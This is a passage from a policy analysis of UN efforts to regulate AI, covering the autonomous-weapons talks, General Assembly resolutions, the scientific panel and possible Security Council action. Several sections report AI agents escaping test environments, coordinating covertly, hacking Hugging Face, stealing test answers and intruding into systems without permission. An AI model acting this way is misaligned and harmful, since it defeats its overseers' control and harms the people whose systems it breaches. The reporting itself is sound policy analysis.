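Bot Mutiny describes the October 2026 vote as 163 states declaring themselves ready to launch negotiations, which probably overstates what the vote meant in Geneva. At least 35 of those states are not in the CCW, which has only 128 parties. Voting for a resolution also commits a government to very little, whereas agreeing to a mandate in Geneva would have sent its diplomats into treaty talks within months. The votes are good evidence that few governments want to oppose the idea in public, but weaker evidence of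 how many would ratify a protocol.

### How the mandate shrank

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow the experts' report. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). In October, an Irish-led group of 50 states had already proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting.

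Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November, the first day of the conference. The best account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which traces the wording of the mandate through a series of closed meetings. Magnus Løvold is at Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| When | Draft wording | What it would have meant |
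|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Treaty talks with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | No agreement on either the task or the result |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A treaty that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, later an instrument that would mix binding and voluntary rules but that states would presume to be a protocol | Probably a treaty, with voluntary parts |
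| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | A text of mixed and uncertain status |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Negotiations on strict rules, legal force undecided |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Drafting with no required content, legal force undecided |

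The first changes were to the purpose of the text. By Thursday, the draft suggested that a protocol would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". The mandate itself now reflected the dispute over whether humanitarian law suffices. Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the convention is already a framework to which the parties attach protocols.

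Løvold has an interest in presenting the result as a defeat, but Reuters saw a draft that supports his account. Its report from the Friday evening, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026), describes a proposal to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", with no immediate move to binding rules. Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments that day.

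During the night, the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" to keep "negotiate", but then lost "negotiate" too. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the existing convention's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Some delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If so, no wording that included "negotiate" could have passed, however little it required.

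The talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. Under the draft final document, as Jurist describes it, the Group of Governmental Experts will write the provisions in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the parties should adopt them as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

### Which governments resisted

Reports agree that Russia was at fault but differ on the role of the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia alone. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was filibustering and not working in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. Løvold puts more of the blame on the United States, saying that both countries gradually weakened the text.

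The two accounts are compatible. Russia caused the final collapse over the wording, but the United States had not agreed to binding rules either and had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, dismissed that proposal and said governments can negotiate a whole treaty within 15 months. A more flexible Russian delegation might have saved the word "negotiate", but it probably would not have produced a mandate for a treaty.

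The position of the large European states is less clear. Bot Mutiny's summary of The Guardian lists the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. But it also reports that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

Most of the other evidence suggests that France and Germany support negotiations. Both were among the 42 states, including 12 other NATO members, that called the draft ready for negotiation in 2025, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Both were also in the Irish-led group of 50 in October 2026. France said the experts' report was a good enough basis for a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems" and regulates systems with some autonomous functions.

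Their support may still have had limits. In their joint statement, the 42 states asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding, and a French ban on "completely" autonomous systems could leave many weapons legal. The two governments might also have accepted a weaker text during the final night to keep the United States and Russia involved, and a journalist could reasonably have described this as advocating a non-binding agreement. But on the public record, it is inaccurate to group them with the United Kingdom, which joined neither statement. The British government has repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum, but it has not backed the negotiations that most CCW members want.

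### What the 2026 decision allows

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. They argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, also called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. The Brazilian ambassador, whose country was one of seven pressing for treaty negotiations, had warned on the last day that ending without a deal would be terrible.

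Under the 2023 mandate, the experts had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have to write the instrument, which gives this defence some support. A mandate to "elaborate" can also produce a treaty. The General Assembly used that verb in 2019 when it set up a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. But the cybercrime mandate specified from the start that the result would be a convention, so the loss of the word "protocol" in Geneva probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate".

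The International Committee of the Red Cross said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Løvold argues that Russia and the United States can each still veto any later move to binding rules, and he expects states that want such rules to pursue them outside the CCW.

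They are right about the veto. Both the experts' draft and the decision on its legal form need consensus, so a government could spend two years shaping the text and then refuse to make it a protocol. The new mandate therefore postpones the dispute that ended the 2026 conference and does little to make it easier to resolve. The outcome could change if Russia and the United States change their positions, or if 65 parties request a conference under Article 8.

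Even without another delay, a protocol would not enter into force until the second half of 2031, assuming the experts finish in late 2028, the parties adopt the text at once, and governments accept it as quickly as they accepted the ban on blinding lasers.

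## Non-binding norms through the General Assembly

Supporters of an AI norm can usually get a resolution through the UN General Assembly, because members vote and none has a veto. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, a single government can block a text. A General Assembly resolution does not bind governments, however, and what it achieves depends on how they use it afterwards.

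### How a resolution can become a norm

The simplest way is repetition. Once the Assembly has adopted a phrase, diplomats copy it into later documents because they know it can pass. For example, "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the title of the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States led. UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) covered the resolution on 21 March 2024. More than two years later, the Assembly proclaimed an International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at Tajikistan's request, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026). By then the phrase was standard UN language, even though the United States had turned against UN work on AI governance. It is also too vague for any developer to tell from it what to do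 differently.

Reporting gives a resolution more practical effect. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and publish them in a report, and it can return to the subject a year later. Governments don't have to reply, but those that do must first work out a position. The Assembly's work on military AI grew this way. A resolution in 2024 led to a call for views and a report, and a second resolution in 2025 led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026.

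A resolution can also supply the text of a later treaty. In October 1963 the Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, and in December it adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. The Outer Space Treaty made much of both texts binding just over three years later. It helped that the United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries then able to put such weapons into orbit, had both said beforehand that they did not intend to.

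Finally, resolutions can help create customary law, because they may show that states believe they have a legal duty. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that judging this requires looking at a resolution's content and the conditions of its adoption. The court found that the Assembly's many resolutions against nuclear weapons did not establish such a belief, partly because several had drawn large numbers of negative votes and abstentions. Resolution 80/23, on human control of nuclear command systems, has the same weakness, since every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

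A resolution that every state accepts is better evidence of a shared belief, but a norm's sponsors often have to make the text vaguer to get that agreement.

### The precedent in cyberspace

The UN's norms for how states behave in cyberspace are the closest precedent for AI. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven of these norms, which are voluntary. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. Another protects the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks. In December 2015 the Assembly, without a vote, called on its members to be guided by the experts' report.

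A permanent forum for discussing the norms took ten years to follow the norms themselves. From 2021 to 2025, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired a working group open to every UN member, and he briefed the Assembly's disarmament committee on its results, as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025) records. The group adopted its final report by consensus. According to Digital Watch, the report created the permanent forum, called the Global Mechanism, which was to hold its first organisational session by March 2026.

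Both the United States and Russia accepted this outcome. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said it was pleased to join the consensus but warned against "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget. Russia backed the resolution but wants the new forum to discuss legally binding agreements. A non-binding process can therefore keep two rivals involved even when they disagree about whether it should ever lead to a treaty.

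Much less is known about whether states keep the norms. No UN body investigates cyberattacks or decides who carried them out, and governments report on their own conduct only if they want to. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that other governments and security companies have traced. On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly endorsed the experts' report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others. Russia denies involvement.

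The norms have at least given governments a standard to cite. When the European Union blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it said that such conduct went against expectations set by all UN members, including Russia. It is very hard to tell whether the norms have also prevented attacks, since an attack that a government decides against leaves no trace. The known cases suggest that the norms do little to restrain a state already at war or preparing for one.

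AI norms might be harder to put into practice than the eleven cyber norms, which states agreed to and which cover what states themselves do. Norms for frontier AI would mostly concern what a few companies do, so each government would also have to pass laws or put pressure on its own developers before anything changed.

### Civilian AI: two resolutions, a compact and a panel

The Assembly's work on civilian AI began with unusual agreement between the United States and China. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution calling for safe systems and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their own AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, and neither resolution went to a vote. Both covered only civilian uses, as Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* notes. China's ambassador,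 Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for governing AI.

In September 2024, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it, both limited to non-military uses. They also agreed to review the Compact at a high-level meeting in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027.

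The Assembly kept the promise eleven months later with resolution 79/325. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes the aims of the two new bodies as sustainable development and a smaller digital divide. The bodies also cover safety, but their official purpose is development, which partly explains why so many poorer countries care about them.

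The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network. Each year the panel must produce a report that assesses existing research. Under the resolution, the report should inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can also produce shorter thematic briefs, but it does no experiments of its own. Its model is close to that of the UN's climate panel, although governments do not approve the AI panel's findings line by line.

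The agreement had ended by the time the Assembly appointed the panel's members. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved Guterres's forty nominees on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, but 72 of the 193 members did not vote. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going well beyond its authority and expertise, according to Newsday's version of the report. Six months earlier, the United States had let the Assembly create the panel without a vote.

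The panel went ahead despite the American vote. Its co-chairs answered questions from the Assembly on 19 June 2026, when the EU said it looked forward to the first report (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)). In September the panel published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, describes the brief's main case. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

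That brief may be the best argument for the panel so far. Most governments have no experts who could work out what had happened, and within about two months they had an account from a body in which their own region was represented. The panel can't make OpenAI do anything about the incident, but governments are more likely to agree on a norm about escaped agents once they accept that some have escaped.

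### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies, researchers and campaigners also attend. The Assembly's president launched it in New York in September 2025. Resolution 79/325 scheduled the first full session for Geneva in 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)'s AI for Good summit, and the second for 2027, at a UN science and technology forum (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

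The July 2026 Geneva session led to a summary by its co-chairs. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it commits none of them to anything. The resolution leaves negotiation until after the second session, when the co-chairs are to look for "common understandings" on priorities that can contribute to the review of the Compact. The Dialogue could therefore produce an agreed text, but it would be non-binding and come in late 2027 at the earliest.

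This schedule is slow given how much governments now talk about AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 raised the subject, compared with only five delegations four years earlier.

### Military AI: the First Committee's resolutions

The Assembly deals with military AI in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The committee's first general text on the subject, in November 2024, listed dangers such as an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to armed groups. It encouraged states to address these problems but did not specify how. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.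 Only North Korea and Russia voted against it.

The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject back in 2025 with a new text that proposed the Geneva talks. According to a United Nations transcript, 63 states had co-sponsored the text by the time they introduced it. The committee votes separately on autonomous weapons, where support has been about as broad.

Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, drew much less support than the general resolution, with 118 votes in favour in December 2025. A government that votes for the general resolution agrees only to keep talking, whereas 80/23 sets out how a handful of states should run their most sensitive systems. Some of those states have allies that rely on their protection and would rather abstain than vote against them.

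The United States supported the committee's work in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against the nuclear text and another resolution on military AI. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. None of these resolutions would impose such control, so the objection must be to where they might lead. Anyone who thinks that resolutions can develop into law should take that worry seriously, because it concerns the same process that supporters hope for.

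### What the split costs

The split between civilian and military AI leaves the military side without a scientific body. The panel can write about a company's agents that hack a platform by accident, but its mandate does not cover an army's deliberate use of similar agents, and the First Committee has no experts of its own. In the first hours after a hack, it may be unclear whether it was a company's accident or a military attack.

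A civilian norm also does not cover military use. Suppose governments agree that developers should report serious incidents with frontier models. If a defence ministry runs one of these models itself, the norm would not cover incidents there, although the model could fail in the same way. A government that disliked the reporting could move more of its AI work under military control.

The number of forums also burdens small delegations, which have to follow AI in the First Committee, the committee on development, the Dialogue and Geneva's weapons talks, often with two or three diplomats to cover every issue. Zambia complained in November 2026 that poorer countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully even in the second Dialogue.

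Keeping military AI on a separate track has probably been worthwhile so far, because it allowed the panel to be created. A proposal to let forty outside scientists examine governments' armed forces would hardly have passed without a vote. China, at least, does not oppose discussing military AI at the UN. Fu said in 2024 that it would support an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. First Committee diplomats could easily improve the current arrangement by using the panel's briefs, which any government can read. Merging the two tracks would mean reopening their mandates, and a vote in November 2026 showed that the Assembly might no longer be able to agree on them.

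### The vote of 79 to 57

The vote was on a Russian draft in the Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft was meant to review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and to confirm that UN members support them. The UN's press release is dated 25 November, but the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported the result at 7:42 that morning in Moscow, when it was still the evening of 24 November in New York.

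Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, which has thirteen paragraphs and leaves out military uses. One paragraph says that governments must respect and protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and the rest are mainly about development. The fullest account, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, describes a central coordinating role for the UN, transfer of technology, protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and stronger "digital sovereignty", which roughly means a state's control over its own networks and data.

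Little of this sounds controversial, and many of the 57 opponents strongly support the panel. Their objections were largely about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Ireland probably meant the review of the Compact. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom pointed out that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected to the substance, saying the draft favoured particular technologies. It probably meant open-source AI, since Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged complaints from others that the draft focused too much on it.

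Chumakov rejected the procedural case, saying Russia had removed the most problematic passages and had not wanted to split the consensus. In his view, Western states really objected to the draft's priority for developing countries and its concern that a few companies and states hold most of the technology. He had an obvious interest in presenting the vote this way. But Cuba also argued that developing countries need a real say in the rules, and Russia could not have reached 79 votes with its close partners alone.

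Mexico's position suggests the procedural worry was genuine, since it voted in favour but still asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 had set a timetable for governments to draw conclusions, and under the Russian text they drew some of them a year early.

| Date | Subject | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
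| March 2024 | Safe AI (American text) | Assembly | No vote | | |
| July 2024 | AI capacity (Chinese text) | Assembly | No vote | | |
| November 2024 | Military AI | First Committee | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| August 2025 | Panel and Dialogue | Assembly | No vote | | |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| February 2026 | Members of the panel | Assembly | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian text on AI governance | Second Committee | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 |

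Sources differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47, and both Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution that the committee approved around the same time, so somebody may have confused the two votes. The result is the same either way, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against.

Russia won 79 of the 136 votes cast, or 58 per cent. That was more than the 69 needed for a simple majority but twelve short of two-thirds. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026, and until then it remains a committee's recommendation. A simple majority should be enough there too, since Article 18 of the UN Charter reserves the two-thirds rule for important questions such as peace and security, and this text is about development. But the Assembly can extend the two-thirds rule to other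 subjects by majority vote, so the 57 opponents could in theory raise the threshold if they won over about half of the states that abstained.

The text looks weaker as a norm than as a resolution. Only 41 per cent of the UN's members voted for it, and more states abstained or voted against it than supported it. Contested votes are no longer unusual, but normally very few states vote against a resolution. The EU complained in 2025 that "almost all previously consensual resolutions" now went to a vote, according to the United Nations, and the Second Committee took recorded votes on twelve of its thirteen texts in this batch. Yet only Argentina and the United States opposed a technology resolution in the committee in 2025 (United Nations (2025)), and the November 2026 resolutions on trade and on sand and dust storms each had three opponents.

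If the Assembly adopts the draft, supporters can cite a resolution that gives the UN a central role in AI, while opponents can point to the vote count. The panel and the Dialogue don't depend on the outcome because their mandate comes from the August 2025 resolution, but they may no longer appear to have every government's support.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, a day before the committee voted, Guterres made a much more ambitious request at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent and credible oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested that governments could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing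 regime and basic requirements for oversight.

At the end of the summit, Guterres told reporters that countries need a shared understanding of new risks and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from each other's accidents. Aviation has worked this way for decades. Guterres did not say what form the framework should take, such as a treaty or a resolution, although "principles-based" suggests a non-binding text.

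The summit gave the idea limited support. According to Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Their Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. That is a reasonable request from countries with very few chips, but it is not a request for a testing regime covering the companies that have most of them.

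Guterres's call has no mandate behind it. Under the Charter, a Secretary-General carries out tasks assigned by the UN's main bodies and can bring threats to peace to the Security Council's attention, but cannot open negotiations among governments. Before work on his framework could start, a member state would have to propose a resolution and the Assembly would have to assign the drafting. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to push for it. When he spoke, governments had not yet chosen his successor. He said he would advise that person that humanity needs proper control of AI to "maintain control of our world".

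A year is also very short by the Assembly's standards. Governments promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and took almost 17 months to approve its members, even though the panel is only advisory and every government had accepted it in principle at the start. A testing regime would be much harder to agree on, and the vote a day after the speech showed that governments could no longer agree even on a text praising what they had already created.

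The most realistic route is probably through existing processes. Governments could adopt a short set of principles on testing and incident reports at the second Dialogue in 2027 or at the review of the Compact. The principles would have to leave out military uses, because both processes exclude them.

Principles of that kind might not satisfy Guterres. In September he warned that voluntary, isolated and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, and that "we need more than good intentions", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An Assembly resolution would make the effort less isolated, but the effort would still be voluntary. The Assembly could set up an office to test frontier models and pay for it from the UN budget, but the office could test them only if the developers, or the governments with authority over them, agreed to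 give it access.

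## What the Security Council could impose

The Security Council is the only UN body that could order a government to let a UN office test its developers' frontier models. The Council has never issued such an order, but it has used the same power to require every country to pass laws against terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

### From a threat to an order

The Council's power to impose measures comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A Council member drafts a resolution, which first has to identify a threat to the peace under Article 39. The Charter doesn't define such a threat, so identifying one is largely a political judgement, and the Council has applied the term to much more than military threats. In 2014, it declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security.

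The draft then sets out measures under Article 41, which covers everything short of armed force. The article gives cutting off trade, communications and diplomatic relations as examples. It does not mention making countries pass laws, but the Council is not limited to the examples. In 1995, appeal judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that Article 41 allowed the Council to create the tribunal, although the article does not mention courts either.

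Under Article 27, the draft needs nine votes and no veto. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let the draft pass without supporting it. The five permanent members need at least four of the ten elected members to reach nine votes, so any seven elected members could block the draft together.

The decisions in a Security Council resolution bind every UN member under Article 25 of the UN Charter. Diplomats argue over a draft's verbs because "decides that all States shall" creates a duty, while "calls upon" normally does not. Under Article 103, that duty takes priority over any conflicting treaty. Countries don't have to ratify the resolution, and the duty can begin on the day of the vote.

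### How Resolution 1540 made law for every state

The closest precedent for an AI rule is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly restrain governments, but the Council wanted to stop terrorists and smugglers from getting such weapons. Less than three months before the vote, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to supplying nuclear technology to other countries.

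The resolution affirms that the spread of these weapons is a threat to peace and invokes Chapter VII as a whole, without citing Article 39 or 41. States may not support non-state actors that try to obtain the weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them, and must control related materials, including by guarding them and checking exports. The laws have to be "appropriate" and "effective", but each country decides what those terms mean.

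A committee of all fifteen Council members tracks compliance. The Council called on states to send the committee a first report within six months, and more than 180 have now reported at least once. Its experts compare each country's laws with a long checklist, and the committee puts countries that need help in touch with those that offer it. It does not investigate suspected violations or punish anyone. The checklist is therefore good evidence of which laws exist, but much weaker evidence of whether border guards and prosecutors apply them. The Council first gave the committee two years and has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently to 2032.

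### The objection that the Council was legislating

The Council had made general law before Resolution 1540. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) traces the Council's counter-terrorism system to Resolution 1373, adopted in 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. That resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. But by 2004 some governments could see the Council making a habit of such laws. Sanctions normally respond to a particular crisis and can end with it, whereas these two resolutions set permanent rules for all states.

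India objected that the Council was taking on legislative and treaty-making powers that the Charter had not given it. Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that a body of fifteen states was too unrepresentative to make law for the rest. It also opposed letting five nuclear-armed countries write non-proliferation rules when they could veto any action against themselves. The main reply was that a treaty would take years and might not cover the countries where smugglers operated.

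The sponsors made some changes, and the final text says that it does not alter anyone's rights or duties under the existing weapons treaties. Pakistan voted for it. Most governments have since cooperated, so the resolution is hard to dismiss as unlawful. The complaint about consent is still fair, though, because a parliament can refuse a treaty but has no say over a Council decision that requires it to change the criminal law.

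### A resolution on AI and biological weapons

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered misuse and loss of control serious enough for the Council to address, not only economic or technology ministries.

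Part of the ban already exists in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit terrorist groups from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. The resolution's export controls also cover "technology" on national control lists, so a state could arguably bring a dangerous AI model under them by listing it. A new resolution that only repeated the ban and mentioned AI would add very little.

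A more useful resolution would specify what governments must require of companies whose products terrorists might use. It could include the following duties.

| What each state would have to do | Who would notice |
|---|---|
| Make it a crime to knowingly supply AI help for a biological weapon | Individuals and armed groups |
| Have developers test powerful models for such help before release | A few AI companies |
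| Have developers protect unreleased models from theft | The same companies |
| Have firms that make DNA to order check orders and customers | Biotechnology firms in many countries |
| Report serious incidents to a committee | Governments |

The rule on DNA might do the most good, because it applies at the point where a design becomes physical material, whichever model produced the design. A testing requirement is harder to write into law. The Council would have to define a powerful model or leave the definition to each country, in which case a developer could look for a country whose definition excludes its model.

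Users can strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download and run it privately, so the resolution would also have to specify whether companies may publish such models. Safeguards get in the way of legitimate users too. According to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), the AI platform Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A model that refuses questions about viruses could likewise hinder vaccine researchers.

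All five permanent members have reason to fear a terrorist with a biological weapon, so biological terrorism is the most promising subject for a binding decision on AI. Agreement is still far from certain. In November 2022, Russia asked the Council to investigate its allegations about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for the draft, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. An AI resolution that avoided states' own laboratories would have a better chance of passing.

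### Why states' own frontier AI is a harder case

The Council's general laws have all been about terrorists and other non-state actors. A cap on frontier training would instead restrict companies in the United States and China, and perhaps those governments' own projects. Either country could veto it, and the United States has told the Council that it opposes new global governance of AI.

A vote in April 2024 shows how sensitive permanent members are about rules on their own conduct. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution affirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons into orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, even though Russia was already a party to the treaty. A resolution limiting frontier AI would have no existing treaty limits to affirm.

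The Council can order a particular country to stop developing a technology, as it did in 2006 with uranium enrichment in Iran, which has no veto. The Council could in theory do the same to a small country with a reckless AI project, but such a country is unlikely to have one of the leading developers.

Companies complicate this division. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority, and a similar definition could cover private AI developers. The Council could then require every state to license its frontier developers or report their accidents, without mentioning governments' own AI. Such a rule would resemble Resolution 1540 much more than a cap on nations would. But it would still fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, so the veto problem would remain. It would also give governments a reason to move risky work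 into state laboratories.

### Three years of meetings

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that James Cleverly, then the foreign secretary, predicted AI would change every aspect of human life. The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. Between the two, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal session on hate speech and false information, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Greece, France and South Korea held another informal session in April 2025, on using AI to maintain peace.

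South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, among the speakers. The debate still covered AI in broad terms. According to the United Nations' record, France's delegate called AI "the major technological revolution of our century" and wanted it to promote peace.

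The Council has found it easier to discuss how it could itself use AI. On 2 September 2026 it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* suggests this is a less contested starting point than regulating military AI, which permanent members are developing. The Council was also due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September, its first on the subject in five years, after reportedly tense talks over issues including the wording on new technology. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and lack the force of a Chapter VII decision.

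### Why France brought frontier AI to the Council

On 23 September 2026, France held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI during its month as Council president. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

France gave two reasons why the subject belonged before the Security Council, the first of which was misuse. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, AI makes expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry available to more people, who can use it for peaceful or harmful ends. This is close to the reasoning behind Resolution 1540, and it is the easier of the two arguments to accept. The Council already treats chemical and biological weapons as its business, so addressing AI that helps people make them would be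 a small extension.

The second reason was that AI systems had started to act outside their developers' control. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, made this argument in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). His main example was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents stole the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities. Barrot concluded that the models posed a real threat and France would be naive to think it knew of every incident.

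These were serious security failures, but the known damage was far smaller than that of a war or an epidemic. France got a better example on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June. But that case still involved one company's agent intruding on one government's system, apparently without orders from any state.

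Barrot's case was probably enough to justify a meeting, since the Council can discuss a danger well before it becomes a threat to the peace, but a binding order would need more. *Aware but Unwired* describes the meaning of Article 39 for AI as underdeveloped and notes that the founders designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct others could trace. The Council could still call escaped agents a threat if enough members agreed, as it did with Ebola. According to Xinhua's Chinese service, Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. France was not asking for an immediate order.

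### What Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for

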